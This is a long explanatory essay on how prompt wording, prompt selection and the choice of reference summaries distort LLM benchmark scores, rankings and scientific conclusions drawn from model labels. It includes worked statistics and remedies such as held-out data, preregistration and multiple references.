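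The losses were also similar across the 18 models that originally scored above 60%, which all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points when synonyms replaced words in the questions. This is what would happen if the synonyms damaged a fixed set of questions. We might expect more variation if sensitivity to wording were mainly a weakness of particular models.

This would also help to explain why larger models lost more accuracy from synonyms on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of size). The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, originally scored 13%, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less. The MMLU result is therefore poor evidence that size makes models fragile, though Kostić and colleagues are right that it does not guarantee robustness.

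The rankings changed less than the scores. On MMLU, Kendall's tau between the original and altered rankings was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure. The lowest value on any benchmark was 0.87. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs swapped order. These swaps matter when choosing between two neighbouring models, but the leaderboard as a whole was fairly stable.

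### The newest models on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, which requires correct answers to all four variants across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

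The drop from about 97% to 86% does not measure prompt sensitivity. A model with a 3% chance of error on each answer would get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if wording had no effect. Some variants also change the objects or the layout, not just the wording. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers.

The questions were also chosen to be difficult for models. Each family was built from a question that at least one of five earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. The benchmark is useful for testing whether a model can be relied on every time.

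### Opinions, honesty and flattery

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) examines whether models can stand in for people in surveys. It includes paraphrased questions about values, which have no right answer but can still test consistency. Eight of the nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase, and the ninth did so about 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for people. This consistency is a fault in a simulated survey, where models should vary as much as people do, but it shows that rewording does not always change a model's answer.

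A five-day project in mid-2026 found much less consistent results in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, with changes ranging from typos and formatting to tone and framing, and 14 models answered them. On the sycophancy test, almost all the models' scores changed more when the prompt changed than when the same prompt was repeated. This pattern was weaker for honesty and persuasion. More capable models did not have clearly more stable scores, and no kind of change had a consistently larger effect than the others.

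The project was too small to settle much. It used only two original prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation four times. On the honesty and persuasion tests, a model's score for a variation therefore came from eight yes-or-no verdicts, so changing one verdict would move the score by 12.5 points. The clearest result was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. But a hypothetical question is arguably a different request, and the link with capability came largely from a few weak Llama models.

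### Longer answers

Romanou and colleagues also ran two tests of longer, generated answers, but only on two open models. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level noise lowered Qwen-32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 48% to 2%. The models had copied the noise into their programs. One wrote "i nt" instead of "int", which stops the code from running even if the logic is right.

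On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding lowered Qwen-32B's score from 65% to 20% but Llama's only from 54% to 49%. Augmentation lowered Qwen's score by 11 points and raised Llama's by 12.

AMEGA, one of the benchmarks Kostić and colleagues used, is the closest to open-ended writing. Models answer 135 questions about 20 medical cases in their own words, and an LLM judge checks the answers against 1,337 criteria from clinical guidelines, for a maximum of 50 points per case. Rewording the prompts with synonyms lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points, and changing their sentence structure lowered them by 0.54. GPT-5-mini, which originally scored 39.6, dropped 2.1 points with synonyms and 1.6 with new sentence structures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped 0.1 and 1.1.

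These losses are small, but a model could mention different symptoms or treatments under each wording and still get almost the same total. Some of the difference may also come from the judge, although the checklist gives it much firmer guidance than it would have when judging a news summary.

None of these experiments measures how much a commercial model's summary changes when someone rewords "Summarize the news in two sentences." Measuring this would require a fixed set of articles, several paraphrases of the instruction and repeated runs of each. Evaluators would also need to check which facts each summary includes, because two summaries can get the same ROUGE score even if they cover different parts of the story.

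## Choosing the prompt that gives the preferred result

People who write evaluation prompts usually try several versions, read the outputs and keep the version that seems to work best. Because scores change with wording, this habit also selects for high scores, even if nobody intends it to.

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in systems that extract information from medical records. Annotators read the model's outputs and correct mistakes, and the team then updates the prompt to reduce errors on a labelled set. Each step is reasonable, but the team keeps the prompt that did best on those particular records.

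Choosing when to stop rewording a prompt can have the same effect. An author who sees a surprising result may suspect a bad prompt and reword it, but is likely to stop once the result looks right. Suppose two systems are equally good and each wording has an independent 50% chance of putting the author's favourite ahead. If the author tries up to four wordings and stops as soon as the favourite is ahead, it will come out ahead about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

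In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) compare choosing a prompt for its results to p-hacking, where researchers adjust a statistical analysis until the result is significant. They also coin the term "PARKing", for Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes. Their opinion paper includes no experiments, and its advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". Selection bias supports a milder conclusion, that researchers can't use the same data to choose a prompt and to measure how good it is.

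### The best of ten equal prompts

Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator tries each on 100 items. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

Some prompts will score above 70% by luck and others below it. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

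expected best score ≈ 70 + 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 77%

The evaluator reports 77% for a prompt that is no better than the other nine. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, explains the general case with Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as high as the largest of their expected values.

The gap grows slowly with the number of prompts. The multiplier is 1.03 for four prompts and 2.51 for 100, so the best score would be about 75% with four and 81% with 100. Using more items per prompt reduces the gap more than trying fewer prompts does. With 400 items per prompt, the standard error halves and the best of ten prompts scores about 73.5%.

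These figures assume independent errors, but evaluators normally try every prompt on the same items. If those items happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't help any one prompt stand out. In the extreme case where all ten prompts produce the same answers, the scores are identical and there is nothing to select. If r is the correlation between the errors of two prompts,

expected gap ≈ 1.54 × 4.6 × √(1 − r)

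Brittlebench's brittleness figures give a rough estimate of r, which is about one minus the prompt's share of the variance. If that share is a half, as in most of the open models, r is 0.5 and the best of ten scores is about 75%. If it is a quarter, roughly as in the commercial models, r is 0.75 and the best score is about 73.5%.

### Luck and real advantages

Real prompts differ in quality. Suppose the ten true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the errors are again independent. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4.6² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.5 points, and the best of ten scores about 80%. True differences between prompts account for half of the variance in scores. On average, they therefore account for half of the winning prompt's ten-point lead over the mean, so its true accuracy is about 75%.

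Held-out items, which nobody used when choosing the prompt, remove the lucky half. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend splitting the labelled data into three parts:

1. **Explore**, with 10–20% of the data. Researchers can inspect errors and rewrite prompts as much as they like.
2. **Select**, with 40–60%. They compare a fixed list of prompts and keep the best, with no further edits.
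3. **Evaluate**, with 20–30%. They run only the chosen prompt and report that score.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much luck can inflate scores during automatic prompt tuning. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small selection set, and also scored the results on 600 held-out items. In a preregistered study, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. Every round reused the same selection items, so there were many chances to keep a rewrite that scored well by luck.

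The problem was especially clear when the starting instruction was already good. The table shows gains in percentage points for the paper's own loop and for GEPA, a published tool that rewrites prompts automatically. The TREC task is to sort questions by type, and the Banking77 task is to sort bank customers' requests.

| Method and task | Selection items | Gain on selection items | Gain on held-out items |
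|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

An author who ran GEPA with only 16 items would measure a gain of 25 points, almost none of which would be real. GEPA's paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on its published gains. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better prompts over whole runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang estimate that reliably measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

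The other half of the winning prompt's lead in the ten-prompt example is harder to interpret. The prompt reaches 75% on new items, but someone who words the request differently should expect about 70%, and another model may not benefit from the prompt at all. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that more accurate prompts were not necessarily more stable under paraphrase. When they scored prompts on stability as well as accuracy, answers changed less often between paraphrases, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy. A company that will always use its chosen prompt can reasonably quote the 75%, for the same reason that maximum performance is a suitable measure for a finished product, but the figure is too high as a description of the model in general.

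### Tuning one system and not its rivals

Selection can also distort a comparison between systems. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on its own model, reports the best score, and runs a rival with one default prompt. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 70% on both models, the developer's model is still expected to score 77% to the rival's 70%, by chance.

Testing on held-out items would remove a lead that came from chance, but it wouldn't make the comparison fair. If a developer tries ten prompts of varying quality, its model might have a true accuracy of about 75% with the chosen prompt, while a rival has 70% with an ordinary one. Fresh data would confirm the five-point lead. But the rival might have gained as much from ten attempts of its own, and the only way to find out is to tune its prompt equally.

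A fair comparison gives each system the same number of attempts, the same items for choosing among those attempts, and a separate test set. Saying that both systems were "tuned" doesn't establish this. If all the prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 100 attempts would still score almost seven points higher than the best of four. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that the best score on reused data overstates performance more as the search covers more prompts or programs.

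Giving every model the same prompt avoids unequal tuning, but whoever chooses the prompt can still decide which model wins. In Mizrahi and colleagues' letter task, Flan-T5-large came out ahead when the prompt used "excludes", and Flan-T5-XL did when it used "lacks". An author who tried both prompts and published the results of only one would have chosen the winner, perhaps without noticing.

### Thirteen million labels

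The consequences can be more serious when a model's outputs are data for a scientific study. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines studies in which a language model labels texts and a researcher then tests a hypothesis on the labels. In one task, the model classifies sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could use these labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

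They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and wrote or borrowed five to seven prompts for each. Running the prompts on 18 models produced 13 million labels. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they ran a logistic regression on the human labels and another on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. Both tested whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in the other, at the usual 5% significance level. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

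They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of how the model was set up, whether or not anyone intended it. They measured it in two ways.

Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gives a particular wrong conclusion. Among hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, some combination produced a false positive for 94.4%. Among those where the labels did show a difference, some combination hid it for 98.1% and reversed its direction for 68.3%. Someone who searched for a favorable combination could therefore get the result they wanted for most hypotheses. With only the seven strongest models, false positives were still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, so requiring a strong model makes cheating harder but still often possible.

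Risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion from one reasonable combination picked at random. It was about 31% for the strongest models and 50% for the weakest. For GPT-4o, the figure breaks down as follows:

| Result with human labels | Error with GPT-4o's labels | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Finds one | 26.3% |
| Significant difference | Misses it | 31.7% |
| Significant difference | Finds the opposite | 4.3% |

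The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference:

(26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 ≈ 31.2%

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusions differ even though the evidence is almost the same. Baumann and colleagues found that in 34% to 42% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, the two estimated effects did not differ significantly from each other. About half of the hypotheses came from automatic splits, such as whether a text contains a certain keyword, and researchers might test fewer borderline effects than these splits produce. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so its 31% error rate is a poor estimate of the risk with current models. But an error rate near that level would be a serious problem for a field that aims for 5% false positives.

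### Any prompt and the average prompt

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in whether a conclusion was wrong. This seems to conflict with the 94.4% figure, because if prompts hardly matter, choosing one should not be able to produce almost any result.

The 94.4% is the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination misleads, while the variance figure measures whether one kind of prompt misleads more on average. Suppose, for example, that prompt A gives wrong conclusions only for hypotheses 1 to 3 out of ten, and prompt B only for hypotheses 4 to 6. Both have an error rate of 30%, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in errors. But someone who picks a prompt separately for each hypothesis can reach wrong conclusions for six of the ten.

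The variance figure also covers only part of a prompt's effect. The regression included whether a prompt contained worked examples (0.1% of the explained variance) and whether it was detailed or short (0.01%), but not its exact wording. It also had a separate term for labelling accuracy, so any benefit a prompt has through better labels is attributed to accuracy rather than to the prompt. This matters because a model's best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 points in labelling performance on average. The whole regression explained only 15.4% of the variance, so it does not account for most of what determines whether a particular conclusion is wrong.

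The feasibility figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts make up to 90 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, which is the rate a sound test allows, at least one would produce a false positive for 99% of null hypotheses (1 − 0.95⁹⁰). The 94.4% figure therefore shows that a reader who sees one significant result needs to know how many combinations the author tried, but not that language models are unusually easy to manipulate. The average risk of 31% is better evidence that the labels themselves are a problem.

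Lowering each figure also requires a different remedy. A better prompt may lower the average risk a little by improving the labels, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately searching for a preferred result. Baumann and colleagues recommend testing several models and prompts, committing to the list in advance and reporting all the results. Requiring a finding to hold under at least two prompts or two models also made manipulation harder.

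### What human labels can fix

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Discarding the model's labels was often the most effective. A random sample of 100 human labels gave false positives around 10% of the time, while mixing human and model labels without a correction gave 30% to 38%. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%.

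This comparison favours human labels because they also define the right answer. An annotator's mistake counts as the truth, so the only error in a small human sample comes from its size. The advantage of human labels would probably shrink on tasks where people disagree, and Baumann and colleagues removed items on which annotators had disagreed.

Statistical corrections use the human-labelled subset to estimate and offset the model's errors. One of them, Confidence-Driven Inference, brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the share of real effects missed was up to 60 percentage points higher with the corrections than with the uncorrected mixture. They suit a researcher about to announce a discovery but are a poor choice for checking whether a known effect appears in new data.

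Neither remedy shows readers how the author chose the prompt. An author could run the corrected analysis with each of 20 prompts and publish only the most convenient result.

### Committing before the model exists

Preregistration is the standard defence against p-hacking. Researchers file a time-stamped plan before they collect data, so they can't adjust the analysis to fit the results. Preregistration works poorly when a language model produces the data, because anyone can run the model on the texts, look at the results and file the plan afterwards.

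Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that has not yet been released. The researcher:

1. develops the prompt and analysis on current models;
2. preregisters the exact prompts, settings, test and rules for invalid outputs, along with criteria for which future models are eligible;
3. waits for the first eligible model to come out;
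4. runs the plan on that model without changes.

The criteria have to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Otherwise the researcher could reject models until a convenient one appeared.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. None were, and they counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% as AI-written. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, as if an intervention between them might have reduced calorie intake. Intake was lower on the second day about half the time, and they counted a result as manipulated if a model judged it lower at least 53% of the time.

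One study tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per request. Whenever a configuration gave a manipulated result on one model, the study checked whether that result carried over to the next model released. The mitigation rate is the share of manipulated results that did not carry over.

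| Task | Manipulated results | Did not carry over | Mitigation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5–87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2–83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol. They preregistered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model released afterwards was Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had produced manipulated results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six failed to do so on Grok 4.20.

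Much of this is chance, especially for the diaries. With 100 items, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A significance test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 44 manipulated results reached that. Across all models and configurations with usable outputs, 44 of 184 diary results (24%) reached 53%. A manipulated result carried over to the next model 27% of the time, barely more than that 24%, so the diary experiment mainly shows that lucky results don't repeat.

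Testing the chosen prompt on a future model is still useful, because prompt selection exploits luck. A future model serves a similar purpose to held-out items, and the researcher can't secretly look at its results first. But the texts stay the same, so an effect that comes from an unusual sample of texts would probably carry over.

The peer-review results suggest that different models share a bias. Only 12% of all results reached the threshold, but 26% of manipulated results carried over. Four of the six manipulated results that carried over came from giving the model ten reviews at once, which led three consecutive releases from Google and Anthropic to label some human reviews as AI-written. The protocol offers little protection against a prompt that misleads most models in the same way.

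Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan wouldn't prevent manipulated results. Four of the six models released after the preregistration had at least one configuration that gave a manipulated result, so a researcher free to search could have found it. Choosing the configuration strategically before preregistering helped the researcher somewhat, but the mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more. Real effects that Thomas and colleagues introduced into the diary data showed up on the next model about as often as in a repeat with the same model. The median wait for a release was about ten days.

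A researcher could still preregister many prompts separately and report only the one that gave the preferred result, which is a weakness of preregistration in general. The method also suits only studies that use the model as a measuring instrument, such as an annotator, a judge or a writer of references. It makes no sense for an evaluation of a particular model, because replacing the model would change the research question.

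### Adjusting a summary prompt until the references look good

Suppose an author needs reference summaries for a news benchmark. The author has a large model summarise a few articles, finds the results too long and adds "in two sentences" to the prompt. The new summary of a football match leaves out the final score, so the author asks for "the key facts". After eight versions of the prompt, the summaries look good, and the author generates references for the whole dataset.

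The author had no scores to look at, so no score has gone up by luck here. The author selected a kind of summary, with a particular length, opening and view of which facts matter. The selection followed one person's taste, even though a model wrote every word. Another editor might have preferred the version that opened with the comeback and left out the league table. Candidates whose summaries happen to resemble the chosen style will probably score higher under ROUGE or BERTScore, whether or not readers would prefer them.

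A prompt can look good by luck if the author reads only a few summaries. If a prompt produces a flawed summary for one article in ten, all five summaries in a sample will look fine 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An author who keeps rewording the prompt until all five look fine, without lowering the error rate, will need fewer than two attempts on average. With 30 articles, the same prompt would pass only 4% of the time. The author should therefore check the final prompt on articles that weren't used to write it.

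Seeing the candidates' scores while still editing the reference prompt is much riskier. If a respected system scores surprisingly low, the author may conclude that the references are bad and change the prompt. This is the same one-sided stopping rule as before. Ideally, the author would finalise the references before scoring any candidate.

Publishing only the final prompt hides all of this. Fang and colleagues advise keeping a log of prompts, settings and outputs throughout a project, because the final prompt alone is often not enough. Kosch and Feger call for a record of the whole process of writing the prompt, including how many versions failed. For model-generated references, a useful disclosure would include:

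- the final prompt, the exact model and its settings;
- every discarded prompt, with a few words on why the author rejected it;
- who judged the summaries, by what criteria and on which articles;
- whether anyone had seen candidate scores before the prompt was final.

The author can also use the discarded prompts to test how robust the ranking is, by generating references with two or three of the plausible ones and scoring the existing candidate summaries against each set. This takes little extra work because the candidate systems don't have to run again. If the ranking stays the same, the author's taste in summaries had little effect on it. If two systems change places, the author has to establish which kind of summary readers want before using the benchmark to decide which system is better.

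## Human-written reference summaries and the rankings they produce

An author who distrusts model-generated references can use human-written ones, but researchers took the best-known of these from news websites, where they had another purpose. Even references that people write specially for a benchmark can differ enough to change which system ranks first.

### Summaries taken from news websites

CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset for news summarisation, began as a reading test. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, along with the bullet points that both sites add to their articles. They blanked out a name in each bullet point ("Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says") and tested whether a program could fill it in from the article. Later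 researchers joined each article's bullet points into a single reference summary.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the XSum dataset from 226,711 BBC articles. Each article begins with an introductory sentence, usually written by its author. They removed this sentence and used it as the reference summary for the rest. The journalist wrote the rest for people who had already read the introduction, so it may not repeat everything. In one example, the reference reports that two people died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach, and the remaining text opens with the location of "the incident". If a fact appears only in the removed sentence, a system can reproduce it only by guessing or from memory.

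Extraction can also pick up text that isn't a summary. *XL-Sum* (2021), which applied a similar method to BBC articles in 44 languages, found that the first line often held details such as the author's name, so it used the bold opening paragraph as the summary instead.

The source of the references affects which kind of system scores well. Narayan and colleagues tested a program that only copies the opening of each article. Its ROUGE-1 score was 40.7 out of 100 on the Daily Mail articles and 16.3 on XSum. A program that used the reference to choose the best sentences scored 55.1 and 29.8, so copying the opening reached 74% of that ceiling on Daily Mail and 55% on XSum.

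Readers don't rate these references highly. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had people rate summaries of articles from both datasets. Xu and colleagues give rounded overall averages of 3.6 out of 5 for the original references and 4.5 for the language models' summaries, though the study itself reports each quality separately. When freelance writers produced new summaries, raters judged the models' summaries about as good as the freelancers'. The low score therefore reflects the use of bullet points and introductory sentences as references more than the ability of human writers.

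Scoring the CNN/DailyMail references as if they were system outputs gives a similar result. In *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation* (also published as *References Matter*), Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 100 of them with ten new summaries of each article written by crowd workers. Under metrics that count shared words, the original references scored below every system's summaries, with one exception. Under BERTScore, their scores were close to those of the language models. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to style, since bullet points for a website use different words from a crowd worker's summary even when they report the same facts.

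### Whether people write better summaries than models

Recent studies disagree about human-written reference summaries. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) checked the human references in existing datasets against the facts in each conversation. The references scored below the weakest small model on all three of the study's measures. Many were very short, and those for meetings and media interviews missed a large share of the key information. The low scores are partly due to the instructions, because a writer who has to produce a very short summary will do badly on a test of coverage.

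Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found the opposite with five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Crowd workers ranked the human reference above a given model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On five-point scales, the human references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude for coherence. The human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew when people wrote new summaries that no model could have seen in training. However, the material included very long documents, groups of documents and texts in 24 languages, so the result may not apply to short news stories.

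Casola and colleagues' ratings show a similar split on a smaller scale. Three master's students rated summaries of 48 English texts from 12 genres, without knowing who or what had written them:

| Writer | Coherence | Consistency with the text | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
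| Llama 3 (3B) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |

The paper says that the models' summaries typically scored higher than the human ones. They did so in nine of the 16 comparisons and tied in one. On average, the models' summaries scored higher on coherence and fluency, and the human ones on consistency and relevance. All these differences are small, and the models are now old.

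In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had people rate the same summaries with and without a reference for comparison, and the two sets of ratings had almost no correlation. GPT-3 did better against smaller, specially trained models when raters had no reference than when they had one. Ratings without a reference closely followed what the raters liked regardless of the article, and they tended to like longer summaries. The CNN/DailyMail references averaged 55 words, fewer than the summaries of any system tested on that dataset, so the low ratings these references received elsewhere may partly reflect their length.

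### Two references for one sentence

The same candidate summary can score very differently against two good references. Suppose a system summarises a local news story as "The council approved the new bridge on Monday". One editor's reference is "The council approved the bridge on Monday", and another's is "After long debate councillors voted for the crossing".

The candidate has eight words, including all seven words in the first reference, so precision is 7/8, recall is 7/7 and ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.93. The second reference has eight words and shares only "the" with the candidate, so precision and recall are both 1/8 and F1 is 0.13.

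A rival system might have written "Councillors voted for the crossing after debate":

| Candidate | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the new bridge on Monday | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Councillors voted for the crossing after debate | 0.14 | 0.93 |

Each system wins by about 0.8 when scored against one of the two references. The references also differ in content, since one gives the day and the other mentions the debate. BERTScore could match "bridge" with "crossing", but it can't make up for a fact that one editor left out.

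Human summaries of the same text vary widely. Casola and colleagues scored each human summary against the others written for the same text. The average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100, depending on the dataset, although all these summaries were supposed to be good enough to serve as references. For news articles with 11 human summaries each, the gap between an article's highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries averaged about 35 ROUGE-1 points. The average gap across the outputs of 20 systems was less than 20 points.

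### Drawing the references a hundred times

Differences on single articles may cancel out over a whole benchmark, so Casola and colleagues also tested whether the choice of references changes the ranking of systems. The question matters for most summarisation research. Of 21 papers at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) with "summarization" in the title, 19 used a metric that needs references. ROUGE appeared in 71% of the papers and BERTScore in 52%.

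They used three datasets with several human summaries per text:

- **SummEval** has 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with the original bullet points and ten crowd-sourced summaries. The test compared 16 older systems and the four language models in the ratings table.
- **GUMSum** has five summaries for each of the 48 texts that the students rated. Its writers followed detailed guidelines for each genre.
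- **DUC2004** has 489 news documents, most with four summaries of at most 75 characters.

For each text, they drew one human summary at random, scored every system against it and ranked the systems by their average scores. They repeated this 100 times and calculated Kendall's tau for every pair of rankings. The table gives the averages, including those for three metrics not introduced earlier. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared word sequences. METEOR also matches synonyms and word stems, and BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings.

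| Metric | SummEval, 20 systems | GUMSum, 4 systems | DUC2004, 4 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Twenty systems form 190 pairs. With ROUGE-1 on SummEval, a tau of 0.51 means that the rankings from two draws of references order roughly 47 of those pairs differently, compared with 13 for BLEURT. In the worst case, two ROUGE-1 rankings had a tau of −0.04, so one would not have helped predict the other.

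The results for DUC2004 look surprisingly good. Casola and colleagues suspect that this is because the summaries are very short, but the large gaps between systems probably matter more. The four models' ROUGE-1 scores on DUC2004 were 37, 42, 46 and 48, and averaging over 489 documents removes much of the random variation. On SummEval, the same four models were within 1.6 points of each other. Near-ties can also explain BERTScore's poor result on GUMSum, where the four scores ranged only from 90.17 to 90.40.

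The estimates are noisy. With a single reference, averaging over references and taking the best match are the same calculation, yet the paper lists ROUGE-2 on GUMSum as 0.42 for one and 0.35 for the other. Differences of that size between metrics may therefore be noise.

Changing the kind of reference can have a larger effect than choosing another of the same kind. *Not too long do read* (2025) scored researchers' and language models' very short summaries of scientific papers. The human writers ranked first on BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore when the references were other researchers' summaries of the same paper, and last when the reference was the paper's abstract. They may have drawn on the full paper and tended to use new phrasing, so their summaries were less like the abstract.

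### Agreement with human judgement

A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. For example, a metric that rewarded only long summaries would give the same ranking with any references, so Casola and colleagues also compared the metrics with human ratings.

For individual summaries, metric scores correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings. The correlations were higher for the 16 older systems on SummEval than for the four language models on GUMSum. One likely reason is that counting shared words can distinguish a garbled summary from a good one but is much less useful for choosing between two good ones. On SummEval, BERTScore followed human ratings best for every quality except consistency with the article, where METEOR and one version of ROUGE did better. BLEURT had the most stable rankings, but with a single reference it typically agreed with human ratings less than ROUGE did.

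Agreement was generally better for whole systems on SummEval, though many correlations were weak or moderate with only a few references. GUMSum had too few systems for this test. The paper recommends model-based metrics for benchmarks with one reference, which is reasonable advice for stability but does not solve the problem of validity.

### What extra references repair

With several references, an evaluator can score a candidate by its best match or by its average across them. In the bridge example, both candidates get 0.93 by best match, and their averages are 0.53 and 0.54, so an editor's preference for "crossing" over "bridge" no longer causes either system to lose.

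Extra references also made rankings more stable. On SummEval, ROUGE scored against the best-matching reference needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging scores across references worked better, and ROUGE-L became more stable than BERTScore with more than three references. Some of this improvement, however, comes from overlap between the reference sets. Two different sets of ten summaries from a pool of 11 must share nine, so their rankings would agree closely even if ten references were too few. More references also raised the metrics' correlation with human ratings on SummEval, but on GUMSum they left it unchanged or slightly lowered it.

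Word overlap does not measure whether a summary is true, however many references are used. "The council rejected the new bridge on Monday" is false, but it shares six words with the first reference and scores 0.80. "Local politicians gave the planned crossing their backing" is true, but its best score against the two references is 0.25. A third reference might raise the true sentence's score, but under best-match scoring the false one would still score at least 0.80. If several references leave out the same important fact, a candidate that includes it gets no credit for doing so.

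### Three summaries of each Norwegian article

Authors who want better references can commission several from people instead of generating them. For *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation*, Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) hired three writers with backgrounds in journalism or media studies to summarise 63 Norwegian news articles. Each writer summarised every article without discussing its content with the others. Two wrote in Bokmål and one in Nynorsk, which are the two official written forms of Norwegian. Two of the writers then translated the summaries into the other form, so each article has three references in each form. Only 189 of the dataset's 378 summaries are independent, because the rest are translations.

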